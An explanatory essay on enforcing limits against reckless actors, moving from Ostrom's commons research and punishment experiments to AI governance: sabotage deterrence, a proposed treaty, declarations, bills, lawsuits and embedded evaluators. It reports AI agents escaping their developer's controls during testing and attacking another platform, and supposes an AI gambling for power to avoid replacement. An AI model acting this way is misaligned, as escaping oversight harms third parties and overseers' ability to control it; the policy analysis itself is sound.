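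Governments often lack the means to enforce their rules. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) describes how many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. The local rules that had limited use lost their legal standing, but the governments couldn't afford to monitor what people took, so in practice the resources were open to everyone.

A majority can prevent an attempt from succeeding, or it can deter people from trying. Prevention doesn't always require finding the culprit, since air filters that remove a pathogen work no matter who released it. Deterrence requires potential culprits to expect that they will be identified and penalized. Secret surveillance may catch a plotter, but it can't deter one who doesn't know about it. A penalty also can't deter an actor that expects to win so completely that nobody will be left to impose it.

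### How likely must detection be?

Without enforcement, an actor that cares only about its own share, s, gains from an all-or-nothing gamble whenever its chance of success, p, is greater than s. Suppose the majority now catches such gambles in time with probability d and takes everything the gambler owns. The gamble then pays off only if the majority misses it and it also succeeds, so it is worth p(1 − d). The actor is better off behaving if

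p(1 − d) < s,

which means that d has to be above 1 − s/p.

If the gamble has a 20% chance of success, an actor with 1% of the world's resources will be deterred only if d is above 95%, while an actor with 15% will be deterred if d is above 25%.

| Actor's present share | Detection needed if the gamble has a 5% chance of success | If it has a 20% chance | If it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
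| 1% | Above 80% | Above 95% | Above 98% |
| 5% | Any | Above 75% | Above 90% |
| 15% | None | Above 25% | Above 70% |

These figures assume that the majority confiscates everything the actor holds. If it only halts the attempt and lets the actor keep its holdings, no detection rate below 100% will deter an actor whose chance of success p is above its share s. If it confiscates half, the detection rate needed to deter a gamble with a 20% chance of success rises to 97% for an actor with a 1% share and 40% for an actor with a 15% share.

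False accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose the majority wrongly confiscates the property of one in five actors who behave well. An actor holding 15% can then expect to keep only 12% by behaving well, so the detection rate needed to deter it from misbehaving rises from 25% to 40%.

Deterrence can fail suddenly. Suppose twenty actors each hold 1% and can take the gamble with a 20% chance of success. If the majority catches 94% of attempts, all twenty gain by trying, and the majority has a 71% chance of missing at least one. If it catches 96%, none of them should try. But if they all wrongly believe it catches only 90%, they will try anyway, and it has a 56% chance of missing at least one.

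The prospect of losing property won't deter an actor that wants everyone dead, or an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon, so the majority has to prevent their attempts.

### Giving a rival something to lose

The majority can make deterrence easier by giving a small rival a larger stake. Suppose each inspection has an independent 30% chance of finding a forbidden project. It then takes nine inspections to deter a rival with a 1% share from a gamble that has a 20% chance of success. If the majority raises the rival's share to 5%, four inspections are enough, and at 15% one is enough. The first 4 percentage points save five inspections, and the next 10 save only three more.

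The rival might spend its new wealth on the gamble. If a 15% share raised its chance of success to 60%, the majority would need to detect more than 75% of attempts instead of 25%. A safer stake is one that doesn't help in an attack and that the majority can withdraw, such as an income that stops if the recipient breaks the rules. Large stakes are possible only if there are few rivals, because giving 14 points each to ten of them would take more than 100% of the world's resources. And if only dangerous groups receive a stake, other groups have a reason to become dangerous, as they do when a majority gives in to threats.

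People with a stake in a shared resource may also help to enforce the rules. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), Ostrom describes an analysis of 130 forests in a dozen countries. Local people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to monitor what others took, and forests were in better condition where local people monitored them. Monitoring may have protected the forests, but people may also be more willing to monitor a forest that is already in good condition.

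### Rules that lasted

Ostrom and her colleagues collected case studies of shared resources from all over the world. She first looked for specific rules that the long-lasting systems had in common, but couldn't find any. She then compared the successes with the failures at a more general level, and in 1990 she proposed eight principles:

1. Everyone knows the limits of the resource and who may use it.
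2. What users receive is in proportion to what they contribute, and the rules suit local conditions.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase with the seriousness and context of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise.
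8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, with governance at each level.

Satisfying the first principle on paper isn't enough, because a penalty can't deter people who have never heard of the rule. Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve has clear boundaries on maps and in tourist brochures, but in one farming community in its buffer zone, almost 80% of the farmers surveyed knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries.

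By the time Ostrom wrote her chapter in Ingram and Hong's book, one of her students had coded 33 papers that evaluated the principles. Twenty-four were moderately or highly supportive, four were neutral and five were negative. Critics pointed out that the principles leave out other influences, such as group size and leadership. Ostrom answered that these help explain whether people organise, whereas her principles concern whether their arrangements last. Still, comparing successes with failures can't prove that the principles caused the success.

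### Fines work better with conversation

Laboratory experiments can test the effect of a rule more directly. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared agreements without penalties, penalties without agreements, and a single discussion followed by repeated chances to penalise others.

In each round of the basic game, participants divided their tokens between a shared pool and an investment that paid a fixed 5 cents a token. The pool paid well if the group put in a moderate amount, but everyone's returns fell if it put in too much. In some versions, participants could then pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another participant 10 to 80 cents. The table gives results for participants who had 25 tokens a round.

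| Rules | Average return, as a share of the maximum | How often players broke their agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion or fines | −3% | No agreement |
| Discussion before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fines without discussion | 39%, but fees and fines wiped out the gain | No agreement |
| One discussion, then fines | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | Not given |
| Groups that chose their own fines | 93% | 4% |
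| Groups that could choose fines but didn't | 56% | 42% |

When people could fine one another but not talk, they used the pool less. However, they spent so much on punishing one another that they gained nothing overall. A few participants who had been fined seem to have taken "blind revenge" on light users of the pool, whom they suspected of fining them.

Groups that chose their own fines did best. But only six groups had that choice, and the four that took it may already have been more cooperative. Their members had also played before. According to the magazine Reason, another experiment found that communication alone produced larger harvests than communication combined with punishment.

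Discussion worked partly because people cared what others thought of them. In many groups, a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was enough to make a cheater stop. An AI that didn't care about disapproval would respond only to the fine, so these results probably overstate how well discussion would work on an unaligned actor.

### Who pays for enforcement?

Enforcement is itself a public good. Suppose stopping a reckless gamble takes 10 units of resources and saves each of 99 groups 1 unit. Together the groups gain 89 units by stopping it, but a group that stops it alone loses 9, so each would prefer that the others do it. If all 99 contribute equally, each gives about a tenth of a unit and saves 1, but this requires some way of making everyone contribute.

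The same problem arises in small experiments. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute to the group. Each member received 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. Players could then spend a token to deduct 3 tokens from another member.

1. If all four contribute everything, each earns 32.
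2. If one keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24.
3. The free rider has gained 12, so a penalty of 15 makes free riding unprofitable. It costs the others 5 in total.
4. If the free rider then starts contributing everything, every other member earns 8 more in each later round.

A member who pays all 5 tokens for the punishment gains overall if the group plays again and the free rider then contributes. But the other two members get the same benefit without paying. If the group never meets again, the punisher loses 5 tokens.

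People nevertheless punish strangers. In Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), groups played six rounds without punishment and six with it. Contributions fell without punishment and rose with it, although players knew they would never meet the same person twice. Players paid to punish free riders, even though any later contributions from those free riders would benefit only other people. Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter argue in *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms* (2002) that many people tend to cooperate when treated fairly and to punish those who don't cooperate.

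A coalition might therefore find volunteers to enforce its rules. But the experiments let volunteers punish others for only a few tokens, and the targets couldn't stop them. We can't assume that volunteers would also make sacrifices to confront a powerful AI.

### When people punish cooperators

Earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe, including Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), had found that punishment increased cooperation. But when Herrmann and colleagues ran their game for ten rounds with 1,120 students in 16 cities, punishment raised contributions in only 11 of the cities, weakly in some, and had no significant effect in the other five.

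In Melbourne, average contributions were 4.9 tokens without punishment and 14.1 with it. In Athens, they were 6.4 without it and 5.7 with it. The main difference was whom people punished. In some cities, players punished those who matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as they punished free riders. Average contributions were lower in the cities where people did this more.

Revenge is one likely explanation, since people who had just been punished were more likely to punish cooperators in the next round. Some may also have resented generous players for making them look bad. Punishing cooperators weakens the incentive to contribute, just as false accusations do in the deterrence calculation, because good behaviour no longer protects people from punishment. *Who punishes?* notes that a reanalysis of the data found similar results when it looked at punishment of people who gave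 more than their group's average.

Players punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law and norms against tax evasion and benefit fraud were weak. A comparison of sixteen groups of students can't establish what causes this pattern, but the pattern suggests that private punishment works best where public institutions are already good. Herrmann and colleagues think the harm from revenge may help explain why modern societies leave punishment to the state.

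### Small penalties and shared costs

Many of the communities Ostrom studied either pay guards from a fund to which all users contribute or make users take turns monitoring, so the burden doesn't fall only on volunteers who care most about the resource. People who are willing to follow the rules as long as others do can also see that someone is checking.

Ostrom was puzzled to find that first penalties were often very small. According to economic theory, penalties must outweigh the gains from crime even when the chance of being caught is low, and many of these were far too small for that. She concluded that they work mainly as information. The offender learns that others have noticed, and everyone else learns that breaking the rules has consequences.

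Small penalties also do less harm to people who make honest mistakes. Suppose monitors find a careful user breaking a rule by accident in 5% of seasons. A community that expels people for a first offence will expel 40% of its careful users within ten seasons, while one that waits for a third offence will expel only about 1%. Under the third-offence rule, someone who cheats every season and is caught half the time still has a 95% chance of being expelled within those ten seasons.

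### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In that example, monitors take six seasons on average to catch the cheater for the third time. Giving second chances works only if the community can survive the earlier offences. A fishery can usually recover from six seasons of one person's overfishing, but a method with a 5% chance of killing everyone each season carries a 26% chance of extinction over six seasons.

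Learning by trial and error has the same limit. The groups in Ostrom's discussion experiments played ten rounds under the old rules, with poor results, before they were allowed to talk. Ostrom argues that every new policy is an experiment that might fail, and that many communities trying different rules may find better ones than a central agency would. This works for fisheries because one community's failure leaves the others intact. A failure that killed everyone would leave no other community to learn from it.

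A majority could still use graduated penalties for offences, such as filing a late report or refusing an inspection, that come before an irreversible act. It could start with a warning and increase the penalty if the offender continued. This gives people who made an honest mistake time to correct it, but it helps only if preparing for the irreversible act takes longer than the warnings and leaves evidence inspectors can find.

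## What would it take to enforce limits on reckless AI projects?

The largest AI projects currently take a long time to prepare and are hard to hide. They need huge data centres, which satellites can photograph, and advanced chips, which only a few factories make. Governments could therefore find most of them. It is harder to decide who should step in and how far they should go.

| Approach | What people monitor | Who acts | Reckless actor it would probably miss |
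|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage | Rival states' largest AI projects | Spies, hackers and armed forces | A small group with few chips, or a company in the saboteur's own country |
| Treaty | Chips, data centres and large training runs | Governments and international inspectors | A country that doesn't sign, or someone misusing a model that already exists |
| Liability | Harm, usually after it happens | Victims, prosecutors and courts | Anyone who expects failure to leave nobody to sue, or success to put them above the law |
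| Outside inspection | Models and safety practices inside a company | Independent evaluators | A developer that doesn't let them in |

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Their argument has four steps:

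1. A state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals either way. If it keeps control of the AI, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone may die.
2. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They probably can. Insiders can corrupt the training data, hackers can attack the cooling systems, and missiles can destroy any data centre above ground. Building underground takes three to five times as long and can push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.
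4. Each state expects its rivals to do this, so none of them makes the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position but need to keep it stable. They want governments to agree on an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake.

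They fear that without such restraint, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

The scheme relies on threats, but these are more credible than a minority's threat to destroy the world. A state that sabotages a dangerous project gets what it wants, because the project stops. It would have reason to do this even if its warning had failed and it had no hope of influencing anyone, so disabling the project isn't really a threat. At the top of the escalation ladder, however, a state would attack a rival's unrelated assets mainly to put pressure on it. The rival can also make threats, such as promising to treat any strike on its data centres as an act of war. If both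 sides have bound themselves to carry out their threats, neither can back down to avoid a conflict.

### Detection, red lines and escalation

A state has to recognise a bid for dominance before it can stop one. A rival might have 50 large AI projects, one of which is a secret bid. If spies recognise a real bid 90% of the time but also mistake 5% of ordinary projects for bids, nearly three-quarters of the projects they flag would be harmless. Even METR found much of Anthropic's internal evidence ambiguous, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually have less evidence.

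Covert sabotage can also pass for an accident because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, training runs are unpredictable. That suits a state that only wants to slow its rival down, but it weakens deterrence, because states won't learn to fear attacks that look like software faults. A state might also mistake a real fault for an attack and retaliate.

Red lines are hard to draw because AI improves gradually. A nuclear test is a single event that other countries can detect, but a developer might automate its research with AI a little at a time, and no single step would seem worth a war. If rivals wait until the danger is obvious, the leading project may already be able to defend itself.

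Sabotage also risks escalation, and it may need repeating, because a state that loses only its data centre can try again. If each act of sabotage had a 2% chance of starting a war, thirty of them would have a 45% chance of starting at least one.

Sabotage therefore looks more useful for delaying a project than for deterring every future one. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they say it works only among rational actors. They would deal with terrorists and other rogue groups separately, mainly by controlling access to advanced chips and protecting the files that contain trained models.

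### A negotiated halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, has drafted an example of an international agreement. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's head, Malo Bourgon, discussed how governments might reach such an agreement.

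He would start with a small agreement between the United States and China not to let companies release models with dangerous abilities, such as expert hacking, for anyone to download. Each country could easily check that the other was complying, since anyone can see a public release. They could then tell each other about their AI systems and hardware, and give notice of certain training runs. If leaders became more worried about losing control of AI, they could concentrate chips in monitored sites and prevent large training runs.

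Bourgon thinks that governments could enforce crude limits today by sending inspectors to data centres. But inspectors who could see little of what the chips were doing would have to forbid a lot of harmless work too. He would prefer chips that can prove how they are used. A chip might need a licence that its owner must renew online every month, and it might run only certain kinds of work. Most of the hardware exists, he says, and the main difficulty is stopping owners from tampering with it. One idea is to seal each chip in an enclosure that destroys it if anyone breaks in.

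Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt because armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger it, and each side would keep working because it suspected the other of doing so in secret. They add that states will break even a formal treaty unless they fear force. This is a good objection to a pledge that nobody can verify, but it is much weaker against the agreement Bourgon proposes. Each proposal also depends on tools from the other. States that rely on sabotage need inspections to avoid attacking the wrong target, and states that sign a treaty need some way to respond to cheating, and that response might well be sabotage. The advantage of a treaty is that everyone knows the rule in advance and a suspect has a chance to explain itself before anyone attacks.

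Bourgon lacks political support. He admits he doesn't know how to get from today's politics to a consensus among world leaders, and MIRI's technical governance team has only six people. He takes some hope from Ronald Reagan, who was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and later negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan already knew that nuclear weapons could destroy cities, while today's leaders have no comparable demonstration of what superintelligence would do.

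### Declarations and bills in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed on much less than a halt. A meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026 produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which the Government of the Netherlands published in full (2026). Developers promised to build ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories endorsed rapid alerts about serious incidents.

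The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the declaration, including France, Britain, Japan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, and notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacks effective means of enforcement. A reckless developer could sign it, decide that outside testing wasn't appropriate for its newest model, and claim to have kept its word.

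Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. He can't compel them to.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the strictest proposal. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Developers would then need approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass Congress and hasn't become law.

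The Sanders-Casar bill shows how hard it is to define a red line. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary the sponsors issued before introducing the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this might cover models already on sale. A narrower definition would spare those models but give developers more room to approach the line. A national ban would also not cover foreign projects, which is why the sponsors want the United States to pursue international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

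Anthropic had been circulating a much milder federal bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws. Requiring proof of imminent danger protects companies from arbitrary officials. But if a project could go from promising to catastrophic in a few weeks, the evidence might arrive too late for a court to act.

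### Lawsuits and inspectors

California is trying to hold a developer responsible under existing law. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the company's controls during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack was predictable and one of 80 known incidents, while OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

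A court case like this doesn't require legislators to foresee every danger, and the state can demand documents that a company would rather keep private. California's suit claims in part that OpenAI is a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal idea that can allow courts to order someone to stop endangering the community and to pay for past harm.

Liability works poorly for the largest risks, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a developer worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. The developer's expected loss is at most $5 billion, a twentieth of that, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the harm. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap for disasters that insurers and courts would survive.

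Outside inspectors can look for problems before anyone is hurt. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR staff access similar to its employees'. The company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

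Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but bank examiners report to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop it from training a model, and both companies chose to admit the evaluators. The arrangements are therefore most useful with a developer that is overconfident and willing to listen. A developer that knows the risk and doesn't care can decline to take part. A law requiring access, and an agency that could act on what inspectors found, would close much of that gap within one country.

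### How long could a limit last?

A limit that relies on counting chips will become harder to enforce as dangerous work requires fewer of them. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips today and inspectors can reliably find any cluster of more than 1,000. If better chips and methods halve the number required every year, a developer will be able to hide the run after six to seven years. If the number halves every six months, this will take a little over three years.

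A halt on large training runs might slow the decline, since researchers would have fewer chances to test cheaper methods at scale. But chips would presumably keep improving for other uses. A limit on training also wouldn't remove the models that people have already downloaded, and the best of these are only months behind the leading companies' products.

Inspectors could respond by looking for smaller clusters. If they looked for clusters of 1,000 chips, they would mostly visit companies and large laboratories. To find clusters of ten, they would have to visit universities and small businesses, and to find even smaller ones they might have to watch what people do with computers at home. A fairly mild inspection system could therefore become intrusive even if its purpose stayed the same.

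### How much policing might survival require?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and asks what would happen if someone drew a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point give people abilities that make devastation extremely likely unless they change how the world is governed. At present, states can't reliably prevent crimes by individuals or small groups, there is no strong global government, and some people would use almost any weapon.

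The remedy depends on the danger. If anyone could make a city-destroying bomb at home, countries would need extremely effective policing. If a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever state attacked first, they would need some authority able to restrain states. AI could create the first danger once capable models became cheap, and the second through a race between great powers.

To illustrate how far policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyrant, but considers it because policing might have to be nearly perfect. If one person in ten million would destroy the world given the means, there are 800 such people today. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the police would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping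 each one.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses the term "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple procedures that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover some under present institutions, and that superintelligence would greatly speed up their discovery.

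### The case against strong enforcement

A government able to prevent every reckless AI project would be extremely dangerous. It would know where the computing power was and be able to turn it off, and with AI doing the surveillance, it would rely on few people who might refuse an unjust order. It might also be reckless itself, as the Pentagon asked for fewer limits in its dispute with Anthropic.

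Carlsmith fears central control partly because its supporters tend to picture their favourite version of it. The version they get may be totalitarian, or merely incompetent. It may stop people from experimenting and learning, or use its power to keep newcomers out, as old guilds did. An approval system for AI could easily keep newcomers out, since the companies already in the lead are best able to satisfy a complicated regulator.

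Excessive caution also does harm. Bourgon himself calls the slowdown of nuclear power a tragedy, because he thinks the public story about its risks became exaggerated and did the world a great deal of harm. Delaying a medicine that AI might have discovered would also lead to deaths, though nobody could identify the victims.

Whether enforcement is worth its dangers depends on how much it would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe and how much it would increase the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and nobody knows either number. Suppose the world faces a 0.5% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and strong enforcement would reduce this to 0.1% but add a 0.3% yearly chance of a permanent dictatorship. The chance of avoiding both for a century would rise from 61% to 67%. If enforcement added a 0.5% yearly chance of dictatorship instead, the chance of avoiding both would fall from 61% to 55%.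 Someone who considers extinction far worse than dictatorship might still choose enforcement in that case, accepting a higher overall chance of disaster to make extinction less likely.

History offers some support for a lighter approach. Nielsen notes that interpersonal violence has fallen over the past four centuries, even though technology has given individuals more power to do harm. One common explanation is that people have become better at cooperating and built better institutions. The decline didn't require watching everyone all the time. But there was no recipe for ruin in those centuries, so we don't know how the same institutions would cope with one.

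These objections are strongest against surveillance of individuals. Inspecting a few hundred huge data centres would intrude on very few people's lives, and a government that knew what ran in them would gain much less power than one that recorded every conversation. Fear of mass surveillance is therefore a poor reason to reject inspections. The main worry is that inspections will lead to mass surveillance as dangerous AI gets cheaper.

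### Lighter monitoring and stronger defences

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a rival country's code on site and report only whether the project complied with an agreement. A human inspector might remember trade secrets or pass them on, whereas the owners could erase the AI's memory after the visit. But both countries would have to trust the AI. The host would worry that it leaked secrets, and the other country would worry that the host had tampered with it.

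Chips that need regular licences would make most inspection visits unnecessary, but whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's economy by withholding them. If every country had to approve each renewal, any one of them could turn off everyone else's chips. If one approval were enough, a country that was cheating could renew its own licences. Requiring a majority would avoid both problems, but hostile neighbours could then vote to turn off a small country's chips.

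Bourgon also sees a role for social disapproval. Tens of thousands of people could genetically modify human embryos, he says, but scientists agreed not to, and the few who break the taboo lose their funding and their colleagues' respect. A taboo wouldn't stop someone who wanted a catastrophe, but it could do more to restrain a large AI project, which needs investors and hundreds of skilled staff, most of whom care what others think. The taboo's effect would shrink as AI replaced the staff.

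Stronger defences would reduce the amount of monitoring needed. Nielsen wants society to accelerate safety along with technology, including kinds of safety that companies have no commercial reason to provide. Whether a pathogen is a recipe for ruin, for example, depends partly on how many people are already immune to it. Bourgon supports defensive measures such as repairing software and screening orders for synthetic DNA, but doubts that anyone can defend against everything.

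Nielsen agrees that some recipes may defeat every plausible defence. His example, which he considers far-fetched, is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth. He finds self-replicating machines that spread like a blight more plausible. The only protection against such a recipe might be to suppress the research that leads to it. Somebody would have to decide which research to suppress without knowing what it would reveal.
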